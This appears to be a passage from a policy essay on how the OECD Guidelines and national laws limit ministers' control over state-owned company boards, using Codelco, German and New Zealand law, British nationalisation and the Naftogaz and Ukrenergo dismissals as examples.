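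The OECD advises removing directors only for good cause and independently of elections. This advice is useful because governments do dismiss boards for political reasons, but it appears only in the annotation to Guideline II.C, and the OECD doesn't define good cause. The annotation to II.F also lists the removal of directors among a shareholder's basic rights. An owner can respect both passages by keeping the right and using it rarely, but a minister who wants to dismiss a board could quote II.F's annotation and ignore II.C's.

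The OECD also advises that owners should generally not use board evaluations to "deselect" existing directors, though evaluations can show what skills a company should recruit next. A director who expects to lose her seat if her colleagues score her badly will be slower to criticise them.

Codelco's law offers much firmer protection. It lists the only grounds on which a directorship can end, and losing the president's confidence isn't one of them. The president or four other directors must persuade the Santiago Court of Appeals to remove a shortlisted or worker director on a ground such as missing four ordinary meetings in a year without an excuse. The president can himself remove any of the three directors he chooses freely, but he must cite a ground and give reasons. Kast left the previous chair, Máximo Pacheco, in place until his term ended on 26 May.

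The one important exception is that the president alone may remove any director who voted for a decision that seriously broke the law or caused the company significant harm. A mining company makes large and risky investments, so a hostile president could describe a failed project as significant harm and dismiss everyone who approved it. He would have to give reasons but wouldn't need to go to court first. The exception is still less dangerous than dismissal at will because it covers only votes in favour, so a director is safe if she votes against the president's wishes. But directors may also learn to vote against bold proposals.

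Renewable terms put a pressure on directors that is weaker than the threat of removal but that removal rules can't prevent. A director who hopes for another four years has a reason to please whoever decides on her reappointment. For the shortlisted seats, the council would have to propose her again, which reduces the president's influence. A single non-renewable term would eliminate the pressure altogether.

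### Do panels favour an elite?

Members of nomination panels may choose people like themselves. Codelco's rules give some support to this objection, because they require all directors except employees in a worker seat to have both a degree from a course of at least ten semesters and five years' experience as a director, manager or senior official. The OECD advises commercial SOEs to recruit independent directors from the private sector, which may draw on the same circle of executives.

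The OECD's remedies are open competition for places in the candidate database, international advertising, and quotas or targets for women. These measures can bring in more applicants, but the same panel still makes the shortlist. The OECD's annotation cites no evidence that they change who is appointed.

A stronger reply is that ministers and presidents draw on the same elite. No panel selected Fontaine, and according to Cooperativa he had sat on the boards of the retailer Falabella, the airline LAN, Banco Bice and Metro. Outsiders can at least challenge a panel's published criteria and push to amend them, which they can't do with a president's private list. For example, if the five-year rule keeps out able engineers, a legislator can propose changing it.

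### Do independent directors lack legitimacy?

Citizens own the company and elect the president, but they have no vote on a recruitment panel's choices, which raises the question of why directors without political ties should control a national asset. Chile's finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, raised a related doubt at a shareholders' meeting on 5 November 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Quiroz plantea un rediseño profundo de la gobernanza de Codelco*. He questioned the attempt to copy the listed-company model, with its independent directors, into state companies. He argued that the shareholder is more absent in state companies and that the state's demand for dividends creates different tensions.

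The ministers had called the meeting because Codelco had overstated its copper output by 42,100 tonnes across 2024 and 2025. The overstatement is weak evidence against independent directors. The board at the time also included three directors whom the president had chosen freely, one of them the chair. Gestión reports that Quiroz himself said the earlier board had questioned the odd figures and received false information from management. Directors with closer political ties would have received the same false information, unless those ties gave them better sources inside the company.

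The meeting also illustrates the main reply to the objection, which is that democratic control does not require directors to be party members. An elected government can exercise that control by setting the company's goals, questioning its directors in public and choosing their successors. The Rio Times' *Chile Weighs Governance Reform at Codelco* (2026) does not quote the ministers demanding board seats. They cannot sit on the board, but they can call another such meeting whenever they have doubts.

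Chile's copper unions instead base a board's legitimacy on worker representation. In August 2026, deputies from the governing side proposed abolishing the board's two worker seats so that all nine directors would answer only to the interests of the company and the state, according to Puranoticia's *Diputados oficialistas presentan proyecto para terminar con representantes de trabajadores en directorio* (2026). El Dínamo's *Trabajadores del cobre rechazan proyecto que les quita representación en directorio* (2026) reports that the unions defended worker directors as an independent check and a guarantee that profits fund social policy, and called the bill a step towards hidden privatisation.

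Worker directors are not neutral, so the law makes them abstain on contracts and negotiations that concern the workforce. But the president doesn't nominate them, and the bill would give seats to him, according to BioBioChile's *Poner orden en Codelco* (2026). If he could fill both worker seats freely, he would choose five of the nine directors without a list. If the seats also kept their present cycle, each new president would have chosen a majority of the board about fourteen months after taking office, even if the council still selected the other four directors entirely on merit.

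## What may a minister tell a state-owned company to do?

A minister who can't fill a board with loyalists may still try to give its directors orders. Under Guidelines II.B and II.C, the state may set a company's goals but should let the company decide how to meet them.

Under Guideline II.B, the state may change its expectations of a company only when the company's mission fundamentally changes. The OECD softens this rule in its annotation, accepting that new circumstances may sometimes justify new objectives, as long as the state doesn't change them too often. For example, if a war cut off a power company's gas supply, the company's mission would stay the same. Its owner could still set new targets under the annotation, but not under a strict reading of the guideline. Neither would allow the owner to change targets because of a bad opinion poll.

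Under Guideline II.C, the ownership entity should normally speak to the board through the chair, with accurate records of the contact. The chair can put a minister's request to the whole board and record it in the minutes, whereas a minister who telephones the chief executive bypasses the directors who supervise that executive. A civil servant on the board shouldn't bring policy instructions to its meetings, because those should come from the ownership entity as objectives for the whole company. If an official oversteps, the company should be able to seek advice or report it.

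The annotation's only example of an operational decision is hiring, which doesn't settle harder cases such as prices, redundancies and site closures. The OECD says the state should publish the areas and types of decision in which the ownership entity can give instructions. The minister can then openly give an instruction on electricity prices if they are on the list. Otherwise, the chair can point to the list and refuse.

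### The permitted channels

An ownership policy, such as Sweden's, sets general rules and public policy objectives for every company in the state's portfolio. It is too broad to settle what one company should charge or build.

An expectation letter, in which the owner tells the board what results it expects, can be more specific. The owner of an imaginary state electricity company, NatPower, might ask for an 8% return on capital and no more than an hour of power cuts per customer each year. The OECD wants owners to state their priorities, so the owner should also say which target matters more if the two conflict. It shouldn't use the letter to tell NatPower which power station to close. The letter isn't normally legally binding on the board, so the owner's main sanction is to replace directors who ignore it. If NatPower has other shareholders, the state generally can't "mandate" objectives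 and can only make its expectations known as a large shareholder.

The OECD thinks such letters also protect boards, because clear expectations help to prevent ad hoc demands. When New Zealand's government reviewed its statements of shareholder expectations, Michael Cullen, then finance minister, said it had no intention of becoming involved in operational matters, according to Scoop's *SOEs in the “not for sale” era*.

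At a shareholders' meeting, the state can elect and remove directors, approve extraordinary transactions, and vote on dividends or on dissolving the company. It should use its votes or explain why it hasn't. These rights rarely extend to ordinary business decisions such as setting next month's prices.

A published public policy objective can require the company to do something it wouldn't do for commercial reasons, such as connecting a remote island to the grid. It can also influence prices, since the definitions in the OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) list affordability requirements as an example of a public service obligation. As with NatTel's village masts, the government should make the obligation public and pay its net cost. If NatPower has private shareholders, the general meeting should approve the objective unless it is already public.

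Parliament can legislate to require almost anything the constitution allows. It could cap the price of electricity for every supplier, and NatPower would have to obey like its private competitors. It could also give a minister the power to issue directions without a new law each time, which would be faster in a fuel shortage or a security emergency at an AI developer.

### What German and New Zealand law allow

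A German government that sets up a company can choose between two common legal forms, and the choice largely determines whether it can give the company orders. In a GmbH (limited liability company), section 37 of the GmbH Act requires the managing directors to follow the shareholders' instructions. A state that owns all the shares can therefore order a price freeze by shareholder resolution. Section 48 requires a sole shareholder to write down and sign such a resolution promptly, but not to publish it. The managers can refuse an unlawful instruction, but not one they merely consider unwise.

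In an AG, or stock corporation, the owner has much less power. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act makes the management board responsible for running the company. Under section 119, the shareholders' meeting can decide a management question only if the management board asks it to. The supervisory board can require its consent for certain types of transaction, which lets it block some decisions, but it can't take over management. It can dismiss a member of the management board only for good cause. But a no-confidence vote by the shareholders can count as good cause unless the reasons for it are plainly arbitrary, so a sole owner still has some leverage.

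The main exception is a control agreement, a contract that lets a parent enterprise instruct the AG's management board. In return, the parent must cover the AG's annual losses. Without such an agreement, the AG fits Guideline II.C better than the GmbH. A government can own a GmbH and still follow the Guidelines, but only if it does not use powers the law gives it.

New Zealand's approach lies between the two. Under the *State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986*, the board makes all operating decisions in accordance with a statement of corporate intent, a three-year plan that includes the company's objectives, scope of activities, performance targets and dividend principles. The board sends a draft to the two shareholding ministers at least a month before the financial year begins. It must consider their comments but doesn't have to accept them.

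If the ministers still disagree, section 13 lets them direct the board by written notice to add or remove provisions on most of these subjects. They can also set the dividend. They must first consult the board and consider the Act's principles, including that the company should be as profitable as comparable private businesses. The board must then comply, and the responsible minister must lay a copy of the notice before Parliament within 12 sitting days. Most of the country's SOEs are subject to this power, according to *General principles*, guidance from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

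The Act doesn't mention price freezes, but a minister might try to present one as an objective or a performance target. The profitability principle counts against this, although "have regard to" is weaker than "obey". Section 7 also makes it harder, because when the state wants a company to provide goods or services to anyone, it must agree with the company to pay "the whole or part" of the price. The state therefore has to pay something, but it could pay far less than the full price.

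The deadline for telling Parliament counts only sitting days, so if Parliament stops sitting for an election, members might not receive a notice from its final week until after the vote. Since 2018, boards have had to publish changes to their statements of corporate intent online as soon as practicable. This rule should make an order about prices public sooner, but it doesn't cover a separate order about the dividend.

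### Requests instead of directions in Britain

In Britain after 1945, ministers had a formal power to direct state-owned industries but usually relied on private requests. The Labour government put coal, electricity, gas and other industries under public corporations, a model that the minister Herbert Morrison had set out in 1933. Ministers appointed the boards and could veto major investment programmes (Tutton 2019, *Political control of state-owned utilities in the UK*). They could also give a board formal directions when the national interest required it, but had to answer to Parliament for them.

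Ministers hardly used their power to give general directions. In February 1952 the fuel minister, Geoffrey Lloyd, told Parliament that neither he nor any of his predecessors since nationalisation had given one to the coal, electricity or gas authorities. Leslie Hale, the MP who had asked, took this as a tribute to the industries' efficiency (Hansard, 1952). But the absence of directions reveals little about how much ministers interfered, because it leaves out anything they asked for informally. The exchange also shows that the power predates the Electricity Act of 1957, to which Woodhouse (2026) traces it in *Power Failure*.

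Ministers did intervene in prices. During a sterling crisis in 1957, the Chancellor asked all the nationalised industries to freeze their prices, as Woodhouse recounts. In the mid-1960s, opposition MPs accused the government of interfering with gas prices. Frederick Lee, the Minister of Power, replied that he had not needed to issue a general direction. But he also accepted that governments had intervened and, according to Hansard, told MPs that without intervention "one of the good effects of nationalised industry would be lost".

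In one case from the 1970s, the electricity boards wanted to raise off-peak prices to an economic level and stop depending on subsidies. MPs from both sides accused the energy secretary of breaking faith, so he asked the Electricity Council, the industry's central body, to hold off. The Council complied for the time being, although he had issued no formal direction. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1975), the Labour MP Arthur Palmer argued that the Council should have refused and asked for a direction or another formal use of the minister's powers.

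Tutton points out that informal requests suited ministers because they avoided parliamentary scrutiny. Ministers may also have had no formal way to stop a particular price rise, because the 1957 Act covered only "directions of a general character". MPs also encouraged intervention. When one complained about it in 1965, Prime Minister Harold Wilson answered that the opposition was always pressing him to interfere more (Hansard 1965).

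The boards had their own reasons to agree to ministers' requests. *State Holding Companies* (Roy, 1974), a Fabian Society pamphlet, observes that governments exercised informal control mainly through finance, and that this control normally extended to investment, purchasing, pricing and staffing. The electricity industry at first borrowed from private investors with a Treasury guarantee, but after 1956 it depended on loans from the Treasury itself. This gave a board reason to accept a minister's request on prices, because it might soon need government money for a power station.

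Boards could still refuse what ministers wanted. In the early years of nationalisation, the fuel minister Hugh Gaitskell wanted higher peak prices to reduce power cuts. The British Electricity Authority was more concerned about the cost of living for the working class, and Woodhouse reports that Gaitskell gave way. In 1961 electricity suppliers gave in to union pressure and broke a national wage freeze, which they would have had less room to do under a formal direction.

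In 1968 Parliament's Select Committee on Nationalised Industries published a report on ministerial control. It found a lack of clarity about purposes and responsibilities, which had in some cases led to "a breakdown of mutual confidence between Boards and Ministries", in a passage Palmer quoted in the Hansard debate. The committee also recommended a statutory power to control fuel prices. In April 1969 the Conservative MP Nicholas Ridley asked the minister, Roy Mason, whether he would take that power or stop trying to control prices. According to Hansard (1969), Mason told him to wait for the government's reply to the report.

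Ridley had identified the main choice, since a power over specific prices would have legalised more intervention but also made it easier to see. In 1980 a later government decided against taking a general power to give specific directions. The Treasury minister John Biffen said it wanted to keep interference in the industries' detailed affairs to a minimum (Hansard, 1980). This is reasonable, since ministers may use a power simply because they have it, but a minister without one can still make a private request. The directions the Department of Industry listed in Hansard (1981) all concerned matters such as loan repayments, reserves, accounts and statistics.

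In 1976 the National Economic Development Office proposed putting "policy councils" between ministers and the boards, but the government rejected the idea. Tutton quotes the economists John Vickers and George Yarrow, who concluded in 1988 that ministers had done the opposite of what Parliament intended, rarely giving general guidance but often making specific interventions. *Investment Planning and Arm's Length Control in a Nationalised Industry*, which draws on the British system, also finds that the controls governments use to keep state-owned companies at arm's length have seldom succeeded. It looks at investment, so the problem went beyond a few politically sensitive prices.

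### A price freeze before an election

Suppose NatPower charges households EUR 0.20 per kilowatt-hour and expects to sell them 10 billion kilowatt-hours between January and June. Its fuel costs have risen, so it plans to raise the price by 10% from 1 January. An election is due in June, and the energy minister wants the price frozen until it is over. If customers use the same amount either way, the freeze would cost NatPower EUR 200 million (10 billion × EUR 0.02).

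The minister could call the chief executive in December. NatPower then announces that it has postponed the price increase for commercial reasons. Officially, the decision was the company's own, so when profits fall, legislators question the directors, who can either take the blame or accuse the minister without written proof. The minister can take credit with voters for low prices while telling the auditors that he never interferes. The public pays later through a smaller dividend or higher prices. If private investors own 30% of NatPower, they bear EUR 60 million of the loss even though they had no say in the decision.

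If the law gives the minister power over prices, he could instead send the chair a written direction and publish it. The board would still have to check that the direction is lawful, but the minister would answer for the freeze, and his opponents could question him about it before the election. NatPower would still lose EUR 200 million, because a direction doesn't come with funding. Even a public freeze would conflict with Guideline II.B, because it isn't a broad mandate and NatPower's mission hasn't changed.

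The government could also create a six-month affordability obligation and ask the legislature to fund the net cost. Suppose the regulator finds that higher fuel costs justify an increase of only 6%, and that the rest of the planned increase would cover NatPower's inefficiency. The state should then pay EUR 120 million rather than EUR 200 million. The minister answers for the policy, legislators for the spending, and the board for the remaining EUR 80 million and for how well NatPower delivers the service. Under competitive neutrality, any private suppliers that serve households should be eligible for the subsidy on the same terms.

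A government can still use a funded price freeze to try to buy votes, and Guidelines II.B and II.C don't prevent that. But voters can see the EUR 120 million and ask whether it should have gone to hospitals. The government could instead give the money directly to poorer households and leave NatPower's prices alone. It would then not need to instruct the company, and customers would still have a reason to save electricity.

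The weakness is that the minister chooses the method, and a private call is easiest for him. Records and reporting channels help only if someone at the company is willing to use them. Following Palmer's advice to the Electricity Council, NatPower's chair could refuse the request unless the minister puts it in a formal direction. He may drop the idea if he doesn't want to defend it in public. But refusing is a personal risk for the chair, so this is more likely to work if the minister can't dismiss her at will.

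## How closely do countries follow the Guidelines?

No government has to write the Guidelines into law, so whether NatPower's chair can refuse a minister's private request depends largely on her country's laws. The figures below on boards and ownership come from the OECD's 2024 survey of 59 jurisdictions. The OECD has since published its October 2026 edition, and some countries may have changed their rules since the survey.

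By 2024 most governments had given boards a clear legal mandate, but far fewer had stopped influencing who sits on the board and who runs the company.

### What governments reported in 2024

The OECD compared national rules with specific recommendations. The number of jurisdictions with usable answers varied from question to question.

| Finding | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The law sets out the board's mandate | 38 of 41 | 93% |
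| The board has full autonomy to set strategy | 27 of 40 | 67% |
| The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive | Not stated | 60% |
| The chair may not be chief executive, or the rules discourage it | 23 of 40 | 57% |
| Boards need a minimum number of independent directors | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| No ban on elected politicians as directors | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| All SOEs use the benchmark definition of independence | 2 of 41 | 5% |

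The 67% for strategy looks low, because all 42 jurisdictions that answered a broader question expect boards to formulate, approve and review strategy. The figures differ because in a fifth of jurisdictions the shareholder must approve the board's strategy, and in another 13% the board can't set one autonomously. Shareholder approval isn't necessarily a problem, because a government that rejects a strategy at a shareholders' meeting at least does so on the record. It becomes a problem if the ministry uses its veto to bargain over prices or site closures.

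In the 40% of jurisdictions where boards don't choose the chief executive, a line ministry or the office of the head of government usually does. According to the OECD's annex, Canada's government appoints and dismisses the chief executive of virtually every parent Crown corporation (the Canadian term for an SOE) and sets their pay. In Colombia, the president nominates chief executives.

The figure for elected politicians probably overstates the problem. Guideline VI.E bars only politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions, so a country can comply without banning all of them. The OECD adds that such appointments may be uncommon even where legal. Latvia has gone further than many countries by requiring officials who join a board to have stayed out of party politics for the previous 24 months.

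Countries fall furthest short on independent directors. Only Finland and Greece apply the OECD's benchmark definition of independence to all their SOEs. Another eight jurisdictions, including Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, apply a matching definition to some companies. Twenty-six have a national definition that differs from the benchmark, and Canada, Czechia, Luxembourg, the Slovak Republic and Türkiye have no definition or equivalent practice.

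But a country can miss this benchmark by a small margin. The most common omission from national definitions is a limit on how long an independent director may serve. A government could bar every supplier, former manager and relative from counting as independent, set no time limit, and be grouped with a government whose rule is much weaker. Sweden and Norway are among the 26.

Governments have also only partly adopted the single owner that Guideline II.D recommends. The OECD found that 53% of jurisdictions had a centralised ownership model, up from 41% in 2021. The executive summary describes the same 53% as "centralised or co-ordinated", which is a looser test because the Guidelines treat a coordinating body as second best. Only 11% had a department, ministry or holding company whose sole job was to own companies.

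Dispersed ownership, in which individual ministries hold the shares, also rose, from 17% to 27%. If the categories stayed the same, intermediate arrangements must have fallen from 42% to 20%. Some governments may have centralised while others let coordination lapse, but the figures could also have changed because different countries answered.

Only 26 of 49 jurisdictions had an ownership policy explaining what they were trying to achieve as owners, and nine reported updating theirs regularly. About two-thirds published an aggregate report on their SOEs, but only 37% of those jurisdictions, or roughly a quarter of the total, included the full range of financial and non-financial information.

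### The benchmarking of 2022–23

The OECD and the European Commission also graded 40 jurisdictions against what the OECD regards as best practice. Each jurisdiction received a category for each practice:

- Category 1 means full alignment at all economically significant SOEs that the central government owns.
- Category 2 means alignment only at listed companies or a selected part of the portfolio.
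- Category 3 means that the country has a practice but it departs materially from the standard.
- Category 4 means that the practice is missing.

Suppose a country requires independent directors only at SOEs listed on a stock market, and NatTel isn't listed. The rule doesn't apply to NatTel, so the country would be in Category 2, however strict the rule is for listed SOEs.

The table below counts the OECD's grades for three practices that are central to arm's-length ownership.

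| Practice | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board nominations | 15 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Minimum number of independent directors | 3 | 18 | 13 | 6 |
| Contact point between state and board | 16 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

Germany, Korea, Sweden, Poland and Costa Rica are in the top category for nominations. Australia, Belgium and Canada are in Category 3, along with Brazil, Türkiye and Ukraine. So even rich democracies with strong public institutions can have appointment procedures that fall well short of the OECD's standard.

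Only Denmark, Finland and Greece are in Category 1 for a minimum number of independent directors. If Category 2 is included, 21 of 40 jurisdictions have an aligned practice for at least some companies, a much higher share than the 15 of 48 in the survey. One possible reason is that the benchmarking gave credit for codes that cover only listed companies, while some governments answered the survey question about SOEs as a whole.

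Third, the OECD wants the chair to be the one who speaks to the owner, but in around half of jurisdictions the chief executive shares the role or is the main contact. In those countries, a minister who telephones the chief executive is using the normal channel, so the board may find it much harder to object.

The OECD's summary row lists the average for contact points as Category 3. But 27 of the 40 jurisdictions are in Categories 1 or 2 and the arithmetic mean is 2.1, so the counts are a safer guide than the listed average.

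No country is in Category 1 for all three practices. Denmark, Finland, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden come closest, each in Category 1 for two practices and Category 2 for the third. Czechia, the Philippines, the Slovak Republic and Türkiye are in Category 3 or 4 for all three.

Four OECD members, Iceland, Japan, Mexico and the United States, did not take part. Without the United States, the exercise leaves out Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that the OECD lists among the world's five largest SOEs by assets. It also has no grades for the country where many of the leading AI developers are based. Cyprus and Malta are missing from the published table, although the OECD describes the exercise as covering every EU member state.

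China, which has about 61% of SOE employment according to ABC Color, wasn't in the benchmarking exercise, so the 40 jurisdictions that were can account for at most about 39%. The results describe how governments behave and give each one equal weight, so Luxembourg counts as much as Germany. They are therefore a poor guide to the rules under which a typical SOE employee works.

### Laws are easier to score than conduct

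Governments supplied much of the data about themselves. The OECD added desk research, changed some answers where it had evidence, and let jurisdictions review the information in 2024. Galvez Mendez and Irmscher, who prepared the 2024 report, also received information and comments from delegates to the Working Party on State Ownership. These delegates were in effect commenting on an assessment of their own work.

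This probably matters little for legal facts, such as whether a statute requires two independent directors, because officials know those rules well and anyone can check them. It matters more for judgements, such as whether a nomination process really protects merit-based selection from political influence.

The annex to the 2024 report has several examples of boards whose formal powers differ from their real ones. In one table, the OECD lists French boards as having the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In the next, it explains that where the French state directly holds a majority, the board only proposes a candidate, and the President of the Republic appoints and dismisses by decree. The OECD also lists Brazilian boards as having both powers, although ministries put forward the candidates. Thai boards have the authority in principle, according to a note, but need government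 approval in practice.

The first of those tables shows that boards have both powers in about two-thirds of 42 jurisdictions. Without France, Brazil and Thailand, the share would drop to about 60%. That matches the OECD's headline figure, but the OECD doesn't explain how it reached it.

Romania's entries in the same annex show a different gap, one between law and practice that a survey of laws alone would miss. Romanian law requires SOEs to disclose their control structures and material risks, but the OECD notes that not all of them comply.

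The OECD has tried to measure the gap between rules and practice more directly in its work on corruption. Its 2026 report scored member countries' integrity rules at 63% and their implementation at 44%, according to Calea Europeană's *Raportul OCDE privind combaterea corupției și integritatea 2026* (2026). The gap was larger in partner countries, at 26 percentage points. These scores cover lobbying, political finance and conflicts of interest in general rather than SOE boards, so they can't be used to adjust the survey's results, but they make it likely that some boards with strong powers on paper have weaker ones in practice. The same report found that only 21% of members' anti-corruption strategies covered SOEs, while 63% covered the private sector.

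Countries can also behave better than their laws require. A country may have no ban on appointing politicians to boards but a firm convention against it. New Zealand's definition of independence falls short of the benchmark, yet the country is in Category 1 for nominations. A low score on one formal rule is therefore weak evidence that ministers control the board, particularly where other safeguards are strong.

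Another problem with the independence figures is that the OECD based its benchmark on the 2015 edition of the Guidelines. The benchmark excludes recent executives, employees and auditors of the company, significant shareholders, recent business partners, and people with family or other close ties to any of them, and it requires term limits. But it doesn't mention ties to the state, which the 2024 definition rules out.

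Even Finland and Greece may therefore have had to tighten their rules to comply with the 2024 edition. Other countries might do better under the new text, because its definition has no term limit. The result of 2 out of 41 measures alignment with an older standard, so it doesn't show how many countries meet the current one.

Missing answers add more uncertainty. The figure for how many jurisdictions require a minimum number of independent directors leaves out 11 of the 59 surveyed. The share with such a rule would be 25% if none of those 11 had one and 44% if all of them did. Differences of a few percentage points between questions, or between 2021 and 2024, therefore mean little.

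### Why governments comply

A government that dislikes the Guidelines can usually ignore them, until it wants something from an organisation that cares about them.

The prospect of OECD membership is one incentive for countries to follow the Guidelines. OECD committees review a candidate's laws and practices against the organisation's standards, including those on SOEs, and existing members must agree unanimously to admit the country. Members can insist on a new law before they vote. Once the country has joined, the OECD can still publish criticism and recommendations, but it has lost its main source of leverage.

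The benchmarking results allow a rough test of whether joining the OECD makes a difference. Eight of the 40 jurisdictions joined after the first edition of the Guidelines in 2005: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia. All eight are in Category 1 or 2 for board nominations, while seven of the 26 older members in the exercise are in Category 3.

This fits the idea that reviewers required newcomers to make reforms that older members never had to make. But with only eight newcomers, there is about a one in eight chance that none would be in Category 3 even if accession had no effect. The newcomers also do no better on independent directors, where five of the eight are in Category 3 or 4, compared with 13 of the 26 older members. If accession helped, it seems to have improved the procedure for choosing directors more than the rules on who counts as independent.

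Lenders and donors have more immediate leverage. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) can make a governance reform a condition of the next loan instalment, and the EU does something similar through the Ukraine Facility, its funding programme for Ukraine. Step 6.11 of the programme's plan requires changes to the SOE law to take effect by the end of 2026, according to European Pravda's *Як ЄС вимагає змінити підходи до управління держкомпаніями* (2026). World Bank funding is also tied to the government's bill.

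On 23 October 2026, a committee of Ukraine's parliament recommended passing the bill at first reading. The bill would make executives answer only to their supervisory boards and give directors access to company documents within five working days of a request. An independent consultant would have to evaluate each board at least every three years, and the state would have to consider the results before reappointing a director. Internal auditors would report directly to the board rather than to management.

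The bill addresses real weaknesses. In the benchmarking, Ukraine was in Category 3 for both board evaluation and oversight of internal audit. The bill came two months before the deadline, which suggests that the money matters, though the government may have wanted the reform anyway.

A lender can check whether parliament has passed a law much more easily than whether a minister has stopped telephoning executives, so loan conditions of this kind tend to produce legislation first and changes in conduct later, if at all. The OECD's 2026 review of Ukraine found persistent gaps in implementation even after the new SOE law. The five-day rule on documents may work better than a general promise of board autonomy, because directors know after five days whether management has broken it.

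Financial pressure also works only on governments that need the money. Canada and Australia, both in Category 3 for nominations, have no IMF programme to lose and joined the OECD decades ago, so their governments face little more than comparison with their peers. This comparison can still be useful to officials who already want reform. Lithuania's Governance Coordination Centre (2026), which sent staff to a Working Party meeting that April, says an OECD study of how countries set objectives for SOEs could help identify improvements in Lithuania.

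Some governments adopt the OECD's standards as a domestic target. Viet Nam, which is not an OECD member, did so in January 2026 with Resolution 79, which requires state-owned enterprises (SOEs) to apply OECD governance principles by 2030. Rode and Ng write in *ASEAN and OECD Alignment on State-owned Enterprise Governance Reforms* that SOE reform in several South-East Asian countries has advanced alongside closer cooperation with the OECD. The cooperation may have encouraged reform, or governments that had already decided to reform may have sought the OECD's help.

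Viet Nam is far from following the Guidelines. The 2024 annex lists eight functions that a country's rules might give to boards, including choosing the chief executive, monitoring managers and handling conflicts of interest. The OECD marked only one for Viet Nam, setting and reviewing strategy. In the survey, the country had no overarching ownership policy, and its SOEs didn't have to disclose material risks or state guarantees.

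A deadline gives reformers in the ministries something to cite when a colleague objects to losing control of a company. But no outside body will withhold money or membership if Viet Nam misses the deadline, and the government can decide what applying the principles means. It could count a company as compliant once it has adopted a new charter, even if officials still choose the chief executive. A more demanding test would be whether boards had gained and begun to use the seven functions they lacked in 2024.

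## What happens when governments interfere despite the rules?

Independent directors hold 61% of board seats at Ukraine's state-owned enterprises (SOEs) and 65% at the 11 most economically important ones, compared with 33% at private companies, according to Finance.ua's summary of the Ukraine Corporate Governance Index 2025/2026. Yet SOE chief executives stay for an average of 2.6 years, compared with nine years at private companies.

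Part of that gap exists because founders or shareholders, who rarely dismiss themselves, run 28% of the private companies in the index. But ministers also forced out some chief executives whom boards had protected. Disputes at three Ukrainian energy companies show how they did it, and governments in Poland, Brazil, Romania and Ghana have found other ways to keep control of appointments.

### Naftogaz and the two-day suspension

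The charter of Naftogaz, Ukraine's state oil and gas company, left it to the supervisory board to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Corporate governance reform under threat*. In April 2021 the cabinet wanted to replace Andriy Kobolyev, who had held the post for seven years.

As Naftogaz's sole shareholder, the cabinet could dismiss the board. At a general meeting on 28 April, it rated the board's work unsatisfactory, ended every member's powers and re-elected them all from 30 April. Before the re-election took effect, it dismissed the chief executive, Kobolyev, and appointed the acting energy minister, Yuriy Vitrenko, to replace him for one year (Interfax-Ukraine, *Supervisory Board of Naftogaz reports violation of corporate governance standards*, 2021).

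The cabinet blamed Kobolyev for a net loss of UAH 19 billion in 2020. The independent directors answered that Naftogaz would have made a profit of UAH 3.2 billion without its provisions for doubtful debts and the effect of public service obligations that the cabinet had imposed. Some of the doubtful debts came from regional suppliers that hadn't paid for gas they received under those obligations. If the directors were right, the state had worsened the company's results and then used them as grounds for dismissing him.

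Some Ukrainian analysts thought the cabinet had acted lawfully. Chebanenko and Prokip, writing for the Kennan Institute, point out that one law gave power over the chief executive to the board, while another, specific to state property, gave it to the cabinet. They argue the specific law prevails. They also fault the company for sending its annual report only three days before the deadline for the meeting, too late for the cabinet to propose changes to the agenda. The two laws did conflict, but if the cabinet could dismiss Kobolyev itself, it had no obvious need to suspend the board first.

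Vitrenko's eligibility was also in dispute. Ukraine's anti-corruption law restricts former officials from joining companies they recently supervised. The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) found that he had systematically taken part in decisions about Naftogaz as acting minister, and called in *Government's order to appoint NJSC Naftogaz Chairman of the Board* for his appointment to be cancelled. Chebanenko and Prokip reply that the restriction applies only to someone who supervised the company for a full year, and Vitrenko had been acting minister for about four months. On that reading, a minister could supervise a company for eleven months and take it over the next day, which would defeat the purpose of a cooling-off rule.

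The board members resigned together on 30 April, the day the board's powers returned. The cabinet asked them to stay until elections in July, according to Kyiv Post's *Naftogaz supervisory board resigns en masse, government asks them to stay*. The EU, the World Bank and three other international lenders expressed concern in a joint statement published by the World Bank's private-sector arm (IFC, 2021). They called for recognised governance standards but threatened no consequences. Vitrenko kept the job until November 2022.

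### One vote at Ukrenergo

At Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, the government did not need to suspend anyone. The board had seven seats, four for independent foreign experts and three for state representatives, so the state's members could not dismiss the chief executive on their own.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's administration systematically undermined Western-backed oversight* summarises the fullest account, a New York Times investigation. From late 2021 the energy minister, Herman Halushchenko, pressed the chief executive, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, to hire managers with little experience in energy. Kudrytskyi resisted, and the board backed him. When the board's term expired, Halushchenko insisted on giving an independent seat to Roman Pionkowski, a Polish consultant. Two officials said that Pionkowski had scored too low for the shortlist the EU and the World Bank had approved. Another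 foreign director later resigned, and the government left the seat empty.

International lenders expected the dismissal and wrote to the prime minister asking that any decision on Kudrytskyi go to a "fully staffed and majority independent" board, as quoted in Kyiv Post. The board met on 2 September 2024 with six members and dismissed him by four votes to two. According to Kyiv Independent's *Dismissal of Ukraine energy grid chief prompts resignations, international concern*, the stated reason was a failure to protect the grid from Russian missiles. Kudrytskyi said that Ukrenergo had built more than 60 anti-drone shelters at its substations.

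Filling the empty seat might not have saved Kudrytskyi, who would still have lost four to three with a seventh director's support. Pionkowski voted with the three state representatives. Had he voted the other way, the six would have split evenly, which would normally leave a chief executive in place. So the minister's influence over Pionkowski's earlier selection probably mattered more than the vacancy. That influence also didn't show up in the statistics, because Pionkowski counted as independent.

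The two directors who voted against, Daniel Dobbeni and Peder Andreasen, resigned the next day and called the decision politically motivated. They drew international attention to the case, but their departure left three state representatives and Pionkowski in charge of the company. A week later Ukraine's Ministry of Energy opened a competition for three independent seats, and in *Regarding corporate governance NEC Ukrenergo* it described an independent board as a top priority.

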